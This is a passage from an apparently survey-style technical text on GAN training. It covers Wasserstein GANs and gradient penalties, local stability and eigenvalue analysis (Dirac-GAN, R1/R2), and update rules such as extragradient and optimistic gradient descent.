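Arjovsky and colleagues proved that when the critic f is optimal, the generator's gradient with f held fixed is the true gradient of W. An optimal discriminator likewise gives the true gradient of the JSD, but that gradient vanishes when the distributions separate, whereas the gradient of W does not. They therefore recommended training the critic as far as possible. They also claimed that a fully trained critic makes mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from optimising the generator against a fixed opponent. But their algorithm trains the critic for only five steps per generator update, which may leave it well short of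 its optimum, so the argument does not cover that algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the Wasserstein objective neither makes the problem convex nor removes mode collapse. The choice of distance also does not settle whether the alternating steps converge.

"Wasserstein GAN" compared its method with ordinary GAN training on photographs of bedrooms, using three generators. Both methods produced good samples with the DCGAN generator. Without batch normalisation and with the same number of filters in every layer, the ordinary GAN failed to learn, while the Wasserstein GAN still produced samples. With a fully connected generator, the ordinary GAN showed considerable mode collapse. The paper reported no mode collapse in any of its Wasserstein runs.

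The critic's estimate of the distance also fell as the images improved, so researchers could monitor training without looking at samples. In ordinary GANs, the estimate of the JSD often stayed near log 2 even while the images got better. However, training sometimes became unstable when the critic used momentum or a high learning rate, so Arjovsky and colleagues switched to RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and does not need momentum.

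### From weight clipping to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the critic's slope, and invited others to improve on it. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reported that clipping pushed the critic's weights to the two ends of the permitted range, and that the critic learned functions too simple to capture the shape of the data. In a 12-layer critic, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping thresholds tested.

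Their replacement, WGAN-GP, leaves the weights free and adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

λ(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)², with λ = 10.

Here ∇f(x̂) is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the image, and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty is zero when the slope is 1. Gulrajani and colleagues justified this target by proving that an optimal critic has slope 1 along the lines that join each generated point to the real point matched with it when the earth is moved with the least work. In the example of two point masses, f(x) = −x satisfies this everywhere. But WGAN-GP pairs images at random, so the lines used for the penalty are generally not the ones in the proof.

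To test the method, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 architectures at random, varying the depth, the number of filters, the activation functions and the normalisation. They trained each on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet photographs, once as a standard GAN and once as a WGAN-GP, and counted a run as successful if its Inception score exceeded a threshold.

| Threshold | Successful standard GANs, out of 200 | Successful WGAN-GPs, out of 200 |
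|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 111 | 198 |
| 5.0 | 42 | 189 |
| 7.0 | 6 | 109 |

At each of these thresholds, at most one architecture succeeded as a standard GAN but failed as a WGAN-GP.

Gulrajani and colleagues also trained WGAN-GP on text, where the argument about thin sets is particularly clear. They encoded each character as a list of zeros with a single 1. The generator's outputs were blends of such lists, so a discriminator could reject them simply for containing values other than 0 and 1. WGAN-GP learned to produce 32-character strings that resembled English, with frequent spelling errors. They could not get comparable results from a standard GAN, though they did not claim that this was impossible.

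WGAN-GP was clearly more robust across architectures, but the comparison changed both the distance and the penalty, so it could not show which was responsible. Gulrajani and colleagues suggested adding the penalty to a standard GAN, which could separate their effects.

### The counter-evidence of October 2017

Fedus and colleagues, including Goodfellow, ran that experiment and questioned the reasoning behind the Wasserstein GAN. They argued that a divergence can describe the game's equilibrium without describing the path training takes to reach it. They also pointed out that much of the criticism of "standard" GANs concerned the saturating loss, which published implementations seldom used.

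They trained GANs on the parallel-lines example, using the artificial data on a line described earlier. The generator, G(z) = zW + b with trainable W and b, started on a line parallel to the data. The JSD there is log 2 and gives the generator no direction to move in. The discriminator had one hidden layer and took five steps per generator step. The non-saturating GAN nevertheless moved its line onto the data. In averages over 1,000 runs per setting, it was more sensitive to the learning rate than the Wasserstein GANs, and it fit the data less well in higher dimensions.

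The two point masses help explain the success. Suppose the data are at 0, the generated sample is at 1, and the discriminator's logit is u(x) = a(½ − x), where a sets its steepness. Training the discriminator increases a, because this moves D closer to 1 at the real point and to 0 at the generated one. The generator's gradient pulls the sample towards the data under either loss, and the table gives the gradient's size.

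| Steepness a | D at the generated sample | Pull, saturating loss | Pull, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 9.93 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 0.00091 | 20.0 |

The JSD is log 2 in every row. The generator still receives a useful direction, because the logit slopes down from the real point to the generated one. With more discriminator training, the saturating gradient vanishes and the non-saturating one grows, as Arjovsky and Bottou observed with their frozen generators. The example also suggests that 100 discriminator steps per generator step did harm in Fedus and colleagues' experiments because a step with a fixed learning rate becomes far too long, even though its direction remains right.

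The training run on parallel lines therefore refutes the prediction that a GAN cannot learn where the JSD is flat, but not Arjovsky and Bottou's theorem, which concerns the saturating loss and a nearly perfect discriminator.

Fedus and colleagues also showed that for two widely separated Gaussians, the non-saturating gradient stays large even if the discriminator is optimal. Shannon and colleagues replied that this is no argument against divergences in general, since the divergence that corresponds to this loss, 2 KL(M‖p_data), is also steep when the Gaussians are far apart. Their reply holds for Gaussians because they overlap everywhere, but it does not extend to the parallel lines, where this divergence is infinite until the lines coincide.

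Fedus and colleagues tested gradient penalties by adding two kinds to the non-saturating GAN. One came from WGAN-GP. The other came from DRAGAN, which penalises the discriminator's slope near real examples and whose inventors had justified it with a game-theory argument for the saturating loss. Neither penalty's original justification covers the non-saturating GAN, but both penalties made its training on the artificial data more stable. The WGAN-GP penalty also reduced the harm from 100 discriminator steps.

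They then trained on coloured MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. For each method and dataset, they tried 27 combinations of learning rates and noise dimensions. Both penalties made the non-saturating GAN less sensitive to these settings and tended to improve its best results. With one discriminator step per generator step, the penalised GANs performed about as well as WGAN-GP did with five, so they trained much faster. With only one step, WGAN-GP produced worse samples on all three datasets.

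WGAN-GP kept some advantages. Its samples scored best under a separately trained critic on the digits and CIFAR-10. Its faces came closer to the variety of real faces at more settings, although at some settings it failed to produce faces. Each of the penalised non-saturating GANs still had mode collapse on one dataset. The experiments show that limiting the discriminator's slope helps even without the Wasserstein distance, but they do not show that the choice of loss is irrelevant.

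### How closely the critic measures the distance

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, found that critics that measured W more accurately gave worse images, which is evidence against the idea that WGAN-GP works by minimising W. They first trained a critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which they could compute W exactly. The true distance was 41.21, and the critic's estimates, corrected for its slope, were about ten times too small. A critic in ordinary training has a harder task, because it takes only a few steps before the generator changes.

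They then trained face generators with another method, which measured the distance between minibatches very accurately. The faces were much blurrier than those from WGAN-GP.

Part of the problem is that minibatches give a poor estimate of W between the full distributions. For a simple Gaussian in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues estimated that reducing the error to 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples. Another part, they argued, is that the distance compares images pixel by pixel. A set of blurred, averaged images had a smaller Wasserstein distance from minibatches of real data than a fresh set of real images did, much as averaged digits had outscored real ones on the Parzen measure. Stanczuk and colleagues attributed the success of WGAN-GP to the limit on the critic's slope and to well-chosen settings and, like Fedus and colleagues, called for more study of the alternating updates.

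## Stability near the equilibrium, 2017 to 2026

From 2017, researchers also studied the training updates directly, without assuming that these reduce a distance between distributions. Most of this work examines whether gradient steps make two networks that start near an equilibrium converge to it, circle it or move away.

### The eigenvalue test

The weights of both networks can be written as one vector. With very small training steps, this vector moves at a velocity that combines the generator's downhill gradient with the discriminator's uphill gradient. The velocity is zero at an equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the velocity is approximately the displacement from it multiplied by a fixed matrix, the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in each weight alters the velocity of every weight.

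The eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which may be complex numbers a + bi, describe the resulting motion. Gemp and Mahadevan explain that the real part a gives exponential growth or decay and the imaginary part b gives rotation. With the pair −0.05 ± 0.33i, for example, the networks circle the equilibrium about once every 19 units of time, and their distance from it halves about every 14. Training converges locally if every real part is negative, but not if any is positive. In the game V = xy, the eigenvalues are ±i, so nothing damps the rotation. In general, if the largest real part is zero, the outcome depends on effects that the linear approximation leaves out.

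A simultaneous step of size h multiplies the corresponding part of the displacement by 1 + h(a + bi). When a is negative, that part shrinks only if h is below 2|a|/(a² + b²). Steps must therefore be very small when damping is weak and rotation is fast. Gemp and Mahadevan point out that noise in minibatch gradients can also push the networks out of the region where the test applies.

### The local stability theorem

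In *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, Nagarajan and Kolter applied this test to GANs. They wrote the value function in terms of the discriminator's logit u:

V = E[f(u(x))] + E[f(−u(G(z)))].

The original GAN uses f(u) = −log(1 + exp(−u)), so f′(0) = ½ and f″(0) = −¼. The Wasserstein GAN uses f(u) = u, so f′ = 1 and f″ = 0 everywhere.

At the ideal solution, the discriminator's logit u(x) is 0 wherever data occur. The generator's weights then have no direct effect on their own velocity, because a constant discriminator gives every generator the same score, so all the damping has to come from the discriminator. A value x that is equally common among real and generated samples contributes f(u(x)) + f(−u(x)) to V. With the original loss, this sum is highest at u(x) = 0, so training pulls the logit back to zero. This also damps the generator's motion, since each network's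 motion depends on the other's. With the Wasserstein loss, the two terms cancel, so nothing pulls the logit back.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that simultaneous gradient training converges locally at an exponential rate, in the limit of very small steps, under four assumptions:

- The generator matches the data distribution exactly, and the logit is 0 wherever data occur.
- f′(0) is not zero and f″(0) is negative.
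- Any small change to the weights either leads to another equally good solution or has a detectable effect. For the discriminator, this means a logit that departs from zero on the data. For the generator, it means a non-zero gradient for the equilibrium discriminator.
- Every generator close to the solution has the same support as the data, meaning that its samples can fall in exactly the same places.

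The result also holds for the non-saturating loss. If the discriminator is linear in its weights, the result doesn't require the generator to match the data exactly, as long as the discriminator cannot tell generated data from real data.

One of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples is small enough to calculate by hand. The data and the noise are both uniform between −1 and 1, the generator is G(z) = az, and the logit is u(x) = wx². The solution is a = 1, w = 0. With the original loss, the eigenvalues there are −0.05 ± 0.330i, so the networks spiral inwards. With the Wasserstein loss, they are ±0.667i. In their plots, the original GAN converges and the Wasserstein GAN orbits the solution.

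To supply the missing damping, they also proposed adding a multiple of the squared length of the discriminator's weight gradient to the generator's loss. This penalty discourages generator updates that would cause a large change in the discriminator. They proved that it makes the Wasserstein GAN locally stable under similar conditions. On the ring of eight clusters, it spread the samples out faster than ten unrolling steps did.

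Nagarajan and Kolter claimed only that training converges near a suitable equilibrium if one exists. They called some of their assumptions "fairly strong". The assumption of equal supports turned out to matter most, because it conflicts with the thin sets that Arjovsky and Bottou had described a few months earlier.

### Two learning rates

Nagarajan and Kolter let both networks learn at the same speed. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave each network its own learning rate, so that the discriminator could keep up with a slower generator. Goodfellow and colleagues had stated this condition informally in 2014, when they wrote that the generator should change "slowly enough".

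Their convergence result applies a theorem that Vivek Borkar proved in 1997. Let b(n) be the discriminator's learning rate at step n and a(n) the generator's. The assumptions are as follows:

- The gradients change at a limited rate as the weights change. Heusel and colleagues note that networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner, do not satisfy this.
- Each learning rate has an infinite sum over all steps but a finite sum of squares, and a(n)/b(n) tends to zero.
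- The errors from minibatches average to zero and have limited variance.
- For each fixed generator, the discriminator's training settles at a locally stable point that varies smoothly enough with the generator. If the discriminator always sat at that point, the generator's training would settle too.
- The weights stay bounded.

Under these conditions, the updates converge to a local Nash equilibrium with probability 1. For example, the rates b(n) = n^−0.6 and a(n) = n^−0.9 satisfy the second condition. With these rates, the generator's rate is about 1/8 of the discriminator's after 1,000 steps and 1/63 after a million. For equal rates, Heusel and colleagues could show only that the weights keep returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

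The theorem covers minibatch noise, which most earlier proofs did not. But its fourth assumption is that the generator would converge if the discriminator were always fully adapted to it. The proof shows that, under its assumptions, the generator still converges when the two networks train on noisy gradients at different speeds.

The experiments do not follow the theorem closely either. Each run used a fixed learning rate for each network, so the ratio of the two rates did not shrink to zero, and in the DCGAN runs the generator had the higher rate. The table gives the best FID from runs with two tuned rates and from runs with a single tuned rate.

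| Model and dataset | Discriminator's rate | Generator's rate | FID, two rates | FID, one rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA faces | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Heusel and colleagues argued that a higher learning rate for the generator does not contradict the theory, because learning rates do not directly determine how much one network disturbs the other. This is true of fixed rates, but it means the theorem is little help in choosing them. The WGAN-GP comparison also cut the number of critic steps per generator step from five to one, which gives the generator more updates in the same time. The results support tuning the two rates separately, but they are weak evidence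 for the mechanism in the proof.

Their toy example, in which one player chooses x to minimise (1 + x²)(100 − y²) and the other chooses y to maximise it, shows a different benefit of separate learning rates. The eigenvalues at the saddle point are real, −200 and −2, so there is no rotation. A shared rate of 0.01 puts x on the edge of instability, and a shared rate of 0.001 makes y converge slowly. Rates of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y shrink both errors by 2% per step. Separate rates help here because the two players face very different curvatures, a problem that also occurs in ordinary minimisation.

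### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, used a two-parameter example to show that unregularised training can fail to converge even when it starts very close to the equilibrium. In their Dirac-GAN, every real example is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number θ. The discriminator's logit is u(x) = ψx. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0.

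The real data contribute a constant to V, because u(0) = 0 for every ψ. What remains is −log(1 + exp(ψθ)). If D is the probability that the discriminator gives the generated sample of being real, the players move as follows:

dθ/dt = Dψ, dψ/dt = −Dθ.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + ψ², therefore changes at the rate 2θDψ − 2ψDθ = 0, so it stays constant. At the equilibrium, D = ½ and the eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, or ±0.5i. The players circle the equilibrium, as they do in V = xy, even though this game uses the logistic loss of 2014.

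The cause is again an overshoot, because the discriminator's slope is steepest when the generated sample reaches the data. Finite steps also behave as in V = xy. Simultaneous steps move the players away from the equilibrium at any learning rate, and alternating steps produced stable cycles in Mescheder and colleagues' simulations. Taking several discriminator steps per generator step does not add damping. The non-saturating loss does slightly better because, in continuous time, its higher-order terms draw the players towards the equilibrium. However, the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long. The eigenvalues are still ±0.5i, and simultaneous steps of any fixed size still fail to converge.

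The Dirac-GAN is consistent with both 2017 theorems because it violates an assumption of each. Nagarajan and Kolter assumed that generators close to the solution have the same support as the data, but a generator at θ = 0.001 never produces 0. Heusel and colleagues assumed that the discriminator's training settles for each fixed generator. With θ = 1, though, a more negative ψ always separates the two points with more confidence, so no best ψ exists. Mescheder and colleagues gave the Dirac-GAN's generator and discriminator different learning rates and saw no sign of convergence. This is because the eigenvalues become ±0.5√τ i when the discriminator learns τ times as fast as the generator, so the parameters rotate faster around the equilibrium but still without damping.

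### Slopes that the data do not control

Training goes wrong in the Dirac-GAN because the loss V does not depend on the discriminator's slope ψ when the generator is correct (θ = 0). A generator that starts exactly at the solution will therefore move away from it unless ψ is also zero.

The same can happen with images if they lie on a thin surface. For example, suppose the data lie along a horizontal line in a plane, the generator reproduces them perfectly, and the discriminator's logit is u = ψy, where y is the height above the line. Every real and generated sample has y = 0, so changing ψ does not affect the classification loss. But the generator's gradient depends on the slope, and any non-zero ψ moves its samples off the line. Mescheder and colleagues proposed this as a general explanation for unstable training. In Arjovsky and Bottou's account, thin sets cause trouble because the discriminator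 becomes perfect, whereas here the trouble remains even when the two distributions coincide.

Data that are merely narrow cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the real and generated numbers are both Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02, the width of each cluster on the ring, and the generator controls only the mean. The eigenvalues are then about −0.0001 ± 0.5i. Training converges in principle, but with simultaneous updates the step size must be below 0.0008, and even at the best step size, halving the distance to the equilibrium takes about 35 million steps. Alternating updates allow a much larger step size, and with h = 1 halving the distance takes about 7,000 rounds.

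The counterexample depends on the discriminator's form. Mescheder and colleagues noted that the Dirac-GAN converges locally if the logit is ψ exp(x) instead of ψx. Since exp(0) = 1, the weight ψ then changes the logit at the data point, and the loss drives ψ back to zero. The eigenvalues become −0.25 ± 0.433i. They called this a full-rank solution because the discriminator's features are rich enough for the loss to control all its final weights.

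They also described energy solutions, in which the logit forms a ridge along the data and falls away on both sides. The slope of the ridge pushes stray samples back towards the data, which stabilises training without any penalty. Nobody had established when such solutions exist for high-dimensional data. The Dirac-GAN proves that unregularised training does not always converge, but it cannot show how often real networks fail this way.

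### Instance noise and zero-centred penalties

One way to control the slope is to add Gaussian noise to both real and generated samples, as Arjovsky and Bottou had considered doing. Researchers call this instance noise. In the Dirac-GAN, noise of standard deviation σ scatters the real points to both sides of 0, so a discriminator with a non-zero slope misjudges some of them. The eigenvalues become

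f″(0)σ² ± √(f″(0)²σ⁴ − f′(0)²).

With the logistic loss and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.0625 ± 0.496i. At σ² = 2, the imaginary part reaches zero and the rotation disappears. However, the generator has to match the noisy data, and heavy noise hides detail.

In 2017 Roth and colleagues derived a penalty on the discriminator's slope as an approximation to instance noise, which avoids adding noise to the samples. Mescheder and colleagues simplified it. For the Dirac-GAN, the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its weight. It adds −γψ to the discriminator's velocity, like friction, and the eigenvalues become

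−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²).

| Weight γ | Eigenvalues | Motion near the equilibrium | Largest stable simultaneous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles | None |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.497i | Slow inward spiral | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Direct approach | 4 |
| 2 | −0.134 and −1.866 | Direct but slower approach | 1.07 |

The critical weight, γ = 1, removes the rotation. A heavier penalty holds the discriminator so close to zero that it guides the generator only weakly.

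Separate learning rates become useful once there is some damping. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves local convergence with a finite ratio between the rates, whereas Heusel and colleagues' theorem needed a ratio that grows without limit. At these equilibria, the discriminator is at a strict local maximum, and the generator is at a strict local minimum once the discriminator's response is taken into account. The paper tests the result on a penalised Dirac-GAN with ratios of 1, 4, 8 and 16. With γ = 0.3, the eigenvalues are −0.15 ± 0.477i at a ratio of 1 and −0.6 ± 0.8i at a ratio of 4. At 16 they are −1.07 and −3.73, which are real, so there is no rotation.

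The penalty's target slope also matters. WGAN-GP penalises slopes that differ from 1, while the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium has slope 0. Near the equilibrium, the penalty therefore pushes ψ away from zero by a nearly fixed amount at each step, however close the generator is to the data, and the players cannot settle. In the Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights, the best critic jumps between the two ends of the permitted range as θ changes sign. Close to the equilibrium, the clipping has no effect and the players move as in V = xy.

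### Which methods converge

Mescheder and colleagues summarised the local results in a table that separates distributions with a density over the whole space from the general case, which includes distributions on thin sets.

| Method | Converges if both distributions have densities | Converges in the general case |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, unregularised | Yes | No |
| Wasserstein GAN | No | No |
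| WGAN-GP | No | No |
| DRAGAN | Yes | No |
| Instance noise | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus optimisation, which penalises the size of both players' gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Roth and colleagues' gradient penalty | Yes | Yes |
| R1, penalty at real samples only | Yes | Yes |
| R2, penalty at generated samples only | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that a proof exists under further assumptions, and "no" means that at least one counterexample exists. The negative results for the two Wasserstein methods hold for a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic steps per generator step. Mescheder and colleagues noted that keeping the critic exactly optimal, or possibly using separate learning rates for the critic and generator, might restore convergence.

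### The R1 and R2 theorem

For general networks, the two penalties are

R1 = (γ/2) E[‖∇u(x)‖²] over real data,
R2 = (γ/2) E[‖∇u(x)‖²] over generated samples.

The gradient ∇u is taken with respect to the image, not the weights, and training subtracts the penalty from the discriminator's objective. Both penalties are zero at the solution, so neither shifts it. They damp changes to the discriminator that alter only its slope at the data, which do not affect the classification loss.

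Mescheder and colleagues proved that with either penalty and a small enough learning rate, both simultaneous and alternating gradient steps converge locally at a linear rate or faster, meaning that each step reduces the distance to equilibrium by at least a fixed percentage. The theorem no longer requires equal supports, but it still makes three assumptions. First, the generator must be able to match the data distribution exactly, with a discriminator whose logit is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the data. Second, the function f in the loss must satisfy the same conditions as before. Third, the equivalent solutions must form smooth surfaces in weight space, and the discriminator must be able to detect any departure of the generator from the data.

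A slightly modified version of the proof also covers the Wasserstein loss, so training with this loss can converge when a suitable penalty provides damping. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extends the proof to a loss that compares real samples with generated ones.

The first assumption is the least plausible for photographs. Mescheder and colleagues left to future work the effects of finite samples and the case of generators that cannot match the data. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* addresses a related problem. A discriminator can have zero slope at every training point but an extremely steep slope just outside the training set, where new generated samples may fall. The paper therefore proposes a zero-centred penalty along paths between samples, not only at the samples.

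Mescheder and colleagues first tested the penalties on four two-dimensional datasets, where they could estimate the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real distributions. They compared five training methods on six architectures, trying up to 24 combinations of optimiser, learning rate and penalty weight for each and training for 50,000 iterations. R1 and R2 performed similarly, and slightly better than unregularised training or WGAN-GP. The small difference suggests that the other methods often found solutions too. On data arranged in a circle, R1 and R2 produced a discriminator that was flat around the data, as the theorem assumes, while unregularised training and WGAN-GP reached energy solutions.

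The differences were larger for images. On CIFAR-10, a DCGAN without batch normalisation trained unstably without regularisation, but both penalties stabilised it. WGAN-GP reached a similar final Inception score with one or five critic steps. Mescheder and colleagues found this surprising, and suggested that WGAN-GP might circle the equilibrium closely enough to produce good images, or reach an energy or full-rank solution.

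They then trained a single GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet categories at 128 by 128 pixels. It soon collapsed without regularisation, but with R1 it trained stably for 500,000 iterations and produced convincing, though not photorealistic, samples from every category. In a separate comparison on this dataset, R1 reached higher Inception scores than WGAN-GP with one critic step. R1 also allowed them to train on faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels without first training at lower resolutions.

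These runs are strong evidence that R1 works in practice, but less direct evidence for the theorem, because nobody measured the eigenvalues of these networks or showed that training had reached an equilibrium. A penalty on the slope could also help far from any equilibrium, for example by stopping the discriminator from becoming too confident.

### Asymmetric regularisation

R1 and R2 regularise only the discriminator. *Asymmetric regularization mechanism for GAN training with Variational Inequalities* (Giagtzoglou, Winands and Franci, 2026) treats training as a search for a Nash equilibrium and regularises the two players differently. It uses variational inequalities, which generalise convex optimisation to games. The natural condition for fast convergence in this setting is strong monotonicity, which requires that any two runs from different starting points always move closer together,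 at a rate at least proportional to the distance between them.

Strong monotonicity is a stricter condition than the eigenvalue test. In the Dirac-GAN with a penalty on ψ, the squared distance from the equilibrium falls at the rate 2γψ² near the solution. It stops falling for a moment whenever ψ = 0, so strong monotonicity fails even though the players still spiral in to the equilibrium. Adding a penalty (ε/2)θ² to the generator's loss makes the condition hold, because the squared distance then falls at the rate 2εθ² + 2γψ². This second penalty is harmless here only because the correct value of θ is 0. If the data lay at 3, it would pull the generator away from them.

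The stricter condition gives a convergence rate. Gidel and colleagues (2018) showed that if the velocity also changes at a limited rate as the weights change, extrapolation from the past, a method that uses each player's previous gradient to look ahead, converges linearly. The approach of Giagtzoglou and colleagues therefore depends on how strongly monotone the regularised game is and how fast its gradients can change, both of which are hard to estimate for a deep network.

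### Controlled-Minimax

In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) took their remedy from control theory, in which engineers design feedback to steady a moving system. They differentiated the equations of continuous gradient training with respect to time to get an equation for the weights' acceleration, then added two feedback terms. One opposes each player's velocity with strength λ, like friction, and the other couples the two players' velocities with strength β.

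Their theorem assumes that the second derivatives of V near the equilibrium are bounded in size by a constant C. If λ exceeds 2C for both players, the velocity decays exponentially at a rate of at least λ − 2C for any β. The result requires no damping in the original game and does not assume that the generator can match the data.

The players can stop before they reach the equilibrium, although Luo and colleagues state the theorem as local exponential stability there. The acceleration depends on the velocity, so players with zero velocity stay where they are. In the Dirac-GAN, C = ½, so λ = 2 satisfies the theorem's condition. If the players start with the velocity of ordinary gradient training and β = 0, they come to rest at about 97% of their original distance from the equilibrium.

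Luo and colleagues actually ran a different algorithm, which multiplies each player's ordinary step by 1 − λ and adds β times the opponent's gradient. It pairs the generator's first weight with the discriminator's first weight, and so on. Near the Dirac-GAN's equilibrium, this gives the eigenvalues −β/2 ± (1 − λ)i/2, so β provides the damping and λ only slows the rotation. But if the discriminator's weight has the opposite sign, as in Mescheder and colleagues' version of the example, the real part becomes +β/2 and the same rule drives the players away from the equilibrium. The order and signs of a network's weights are largely arbitrary, so it is unclear why this pairing should stabilise a large GAN. Luo and colleagues acknowledged the gap between continuous equations and iterative algorithms, and left the stability of the discrete updates to future work.

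Their experiments nevertheless favour the method. In their plots, it spirals in to the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN and covers all eight clusters on the ring, where an ordinary GAN collapsed. They also added it to StyleGAN2-ada, an image generator from 2020, and trained for seven days with nine combinations of λ and β on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | FID, StyleGAN2-ada | FID, best of nine settings |
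|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 pixels | 3.37 | 2.91 |
| LSUN Cat, 256 by 256 pixels | 10.48 | 8.18 |
| Flickr faces, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 7.81 | 5.46 |

The method beat the baseline in 25 of the 27 runs, so the gains do not come only from picking the best setting. The scores also varied less on the last day of training. However, λ was at most 0.1 in these runs, and the theorem implies stability at such values only if the second derivatives are very small. Luo and colleagues reported the variation within the final day but not between repeated runs, so it is unknown how much of the difference a new random start could produce.

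## Changing the order and form of the updates, 2017 to 2026

Penalties such as R1 damp the players' circling by changing the game. From 2017, researchers also tried changing how they updated the networks while leaving the game the same. Many of their methods came from older work on variational inequalities, which already had remedies for circling in games like V = xy.

### Extragradient

When both players of V = xy step at once, each reacts to its opponent's current position, which is out of date by the end of the step. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, uses gradients from slightly further ahead:

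1. Take an ordinary simultaneous step to a trial position.
2. Compute both players' gradients there.
3. Go back to the old position and take the real step with the gradients from the trial position.

For V = xy and step size h, the trial position is (x − hy, y + hx). The minimiser then moves from x to x − h(y + hx) = (1 − h²)x − hy, and the maximiser moves from y to y + h(x − hy) = (1 − h²)y + hx. The cross terms cancel when the squares are added, so the new squared distance from the equilibrium is

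[(1 − h²)² + h²](x² + y²) = (1 − h² + h⁴)(x² + y²).

The factor is below 1 for every h between 0 and 1. At h = 0.1 it is 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value, whereas plain simultaneous steps increase it to 1.64 times that value. A plain step runs along the tangent to the circle. An extragradient step cuts inside the circle because it uses the gradients at the trial position, which have turned slightly further round.

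*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* explains the method as an approximation to an implicit step, which uses the gradients at the point where the step ends. An implicit step divides the squared distance by 1 + h² and converges at any step size, but finding its end point requires solving a system of equations in all the weights of both networks. At h = 0.1, the factors by which the method and the implicit step multiply the squared distance agree to four decimal places.

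Extragradient resembles the unrolling of Metz and colleagues, but unrolling uses lookahead only in the generator's update, where the gradient includes the effect of the generator's weights on the discriminator's future steps. Extragradient moves both networks to the trial position and does not backpropagate through the move. Each extragradient update therefore requires two gradient computations per network.

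With exact gradients, extragradient converges in monotone games. A game is monotone if two runs of continuous gradient play from different starting points never move further apart. Every game in which V is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's is monotone, including every bilinear game, where V is linear in each player's choice. For minibatch gradients, Gidel and colleagues gave a guarantee only for the average of the trial positions, and only if the weights stay in a bounded set. With a fixed step size, their bound does not shrink to zero, and the remaining error grows with the step size and the noise. They noted that GANs built from neural networks are generally not monotone, so neither guarantee applies to them.

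### Optimistic steps

Extragradient uses the gradient at the current position only to find the trial position. Optimistic gradient descent saves this computation by reusing the previous gradient. For the minimiser, the rule is

new weights = old weights − 2h × (current gradient) + h × (previous gradient),

and the maximiser uses the same rule with the signs reversed. This amounts to an ordinary step plus a correction, which assumes that the gradient will change next time by as much as it just did.

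For V = xy and h below ½, after the first few steps, each optimistic step multiplies the squared distance by about (1 + √(1 − 4h²))/2. At h = 0.1 this factor is 0.9899, so the distance after 100 steps is about 0.6 of its starting value. Extragradient gives almost the same result but needs twice as many gradient computations.

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, took the rule from research on online learning and applied it to Wasserstein GANs. For bilinear games in which the players may choose any numbers, they proved that the last iterate, meaning the players' final position rather than an average over the run, ends up within some distance of the set of equilibria. This distance shrinks with the step size. The result is weaker than their summary of it, which described convergence to an equilibrium. In V = xy, however, the factor above shows that the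 players do converge to the equilibrium at a fixed step size.

The small Wasserstein GAN V = w(μ − b), in which the generator only shifts its noise, belongs to this class, but a GAN with deep networks does not. Daskalakis and colleagues simulated the small GAN with two-dimensional data centred on (3, 4). Training with plain steps kept cycling, even with a gradient penalty or momentum. Training the discriminator several times per generator step narrowed the cycles more than the other changes but did not remove them. With optimistic steps, the generator settled at the right mean.

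Their next test used 40,000 artificial DNA sequences of six letters each. They drew the sequences from a known distribution, so they could compute the KL divergence between that distribution and the generator's. For each optimiser and learning rate, they trained 50 GANs with small convolutional networks. When they chose the learning rate and stopping point by the discriminator's loss on held-out sequences, optimistic training reached a lower divergence than gradient descent, with or without momentum or adaptive step sizes. When they used the weights from the last epoch instead, an optimistic version of Adam did best.

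Optimistic training also worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with the five that Arjovsky and colleagues had recommended. This fits the method's reasoning, because the previous gradient predicts the next one less well when the opponent has taken five steps in between. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step reached higher Inception scores than ordinary Adam with five. Daskalakis and colleagues repeated this comparison over 35 runs of 30 epochs.

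### Negative momentum

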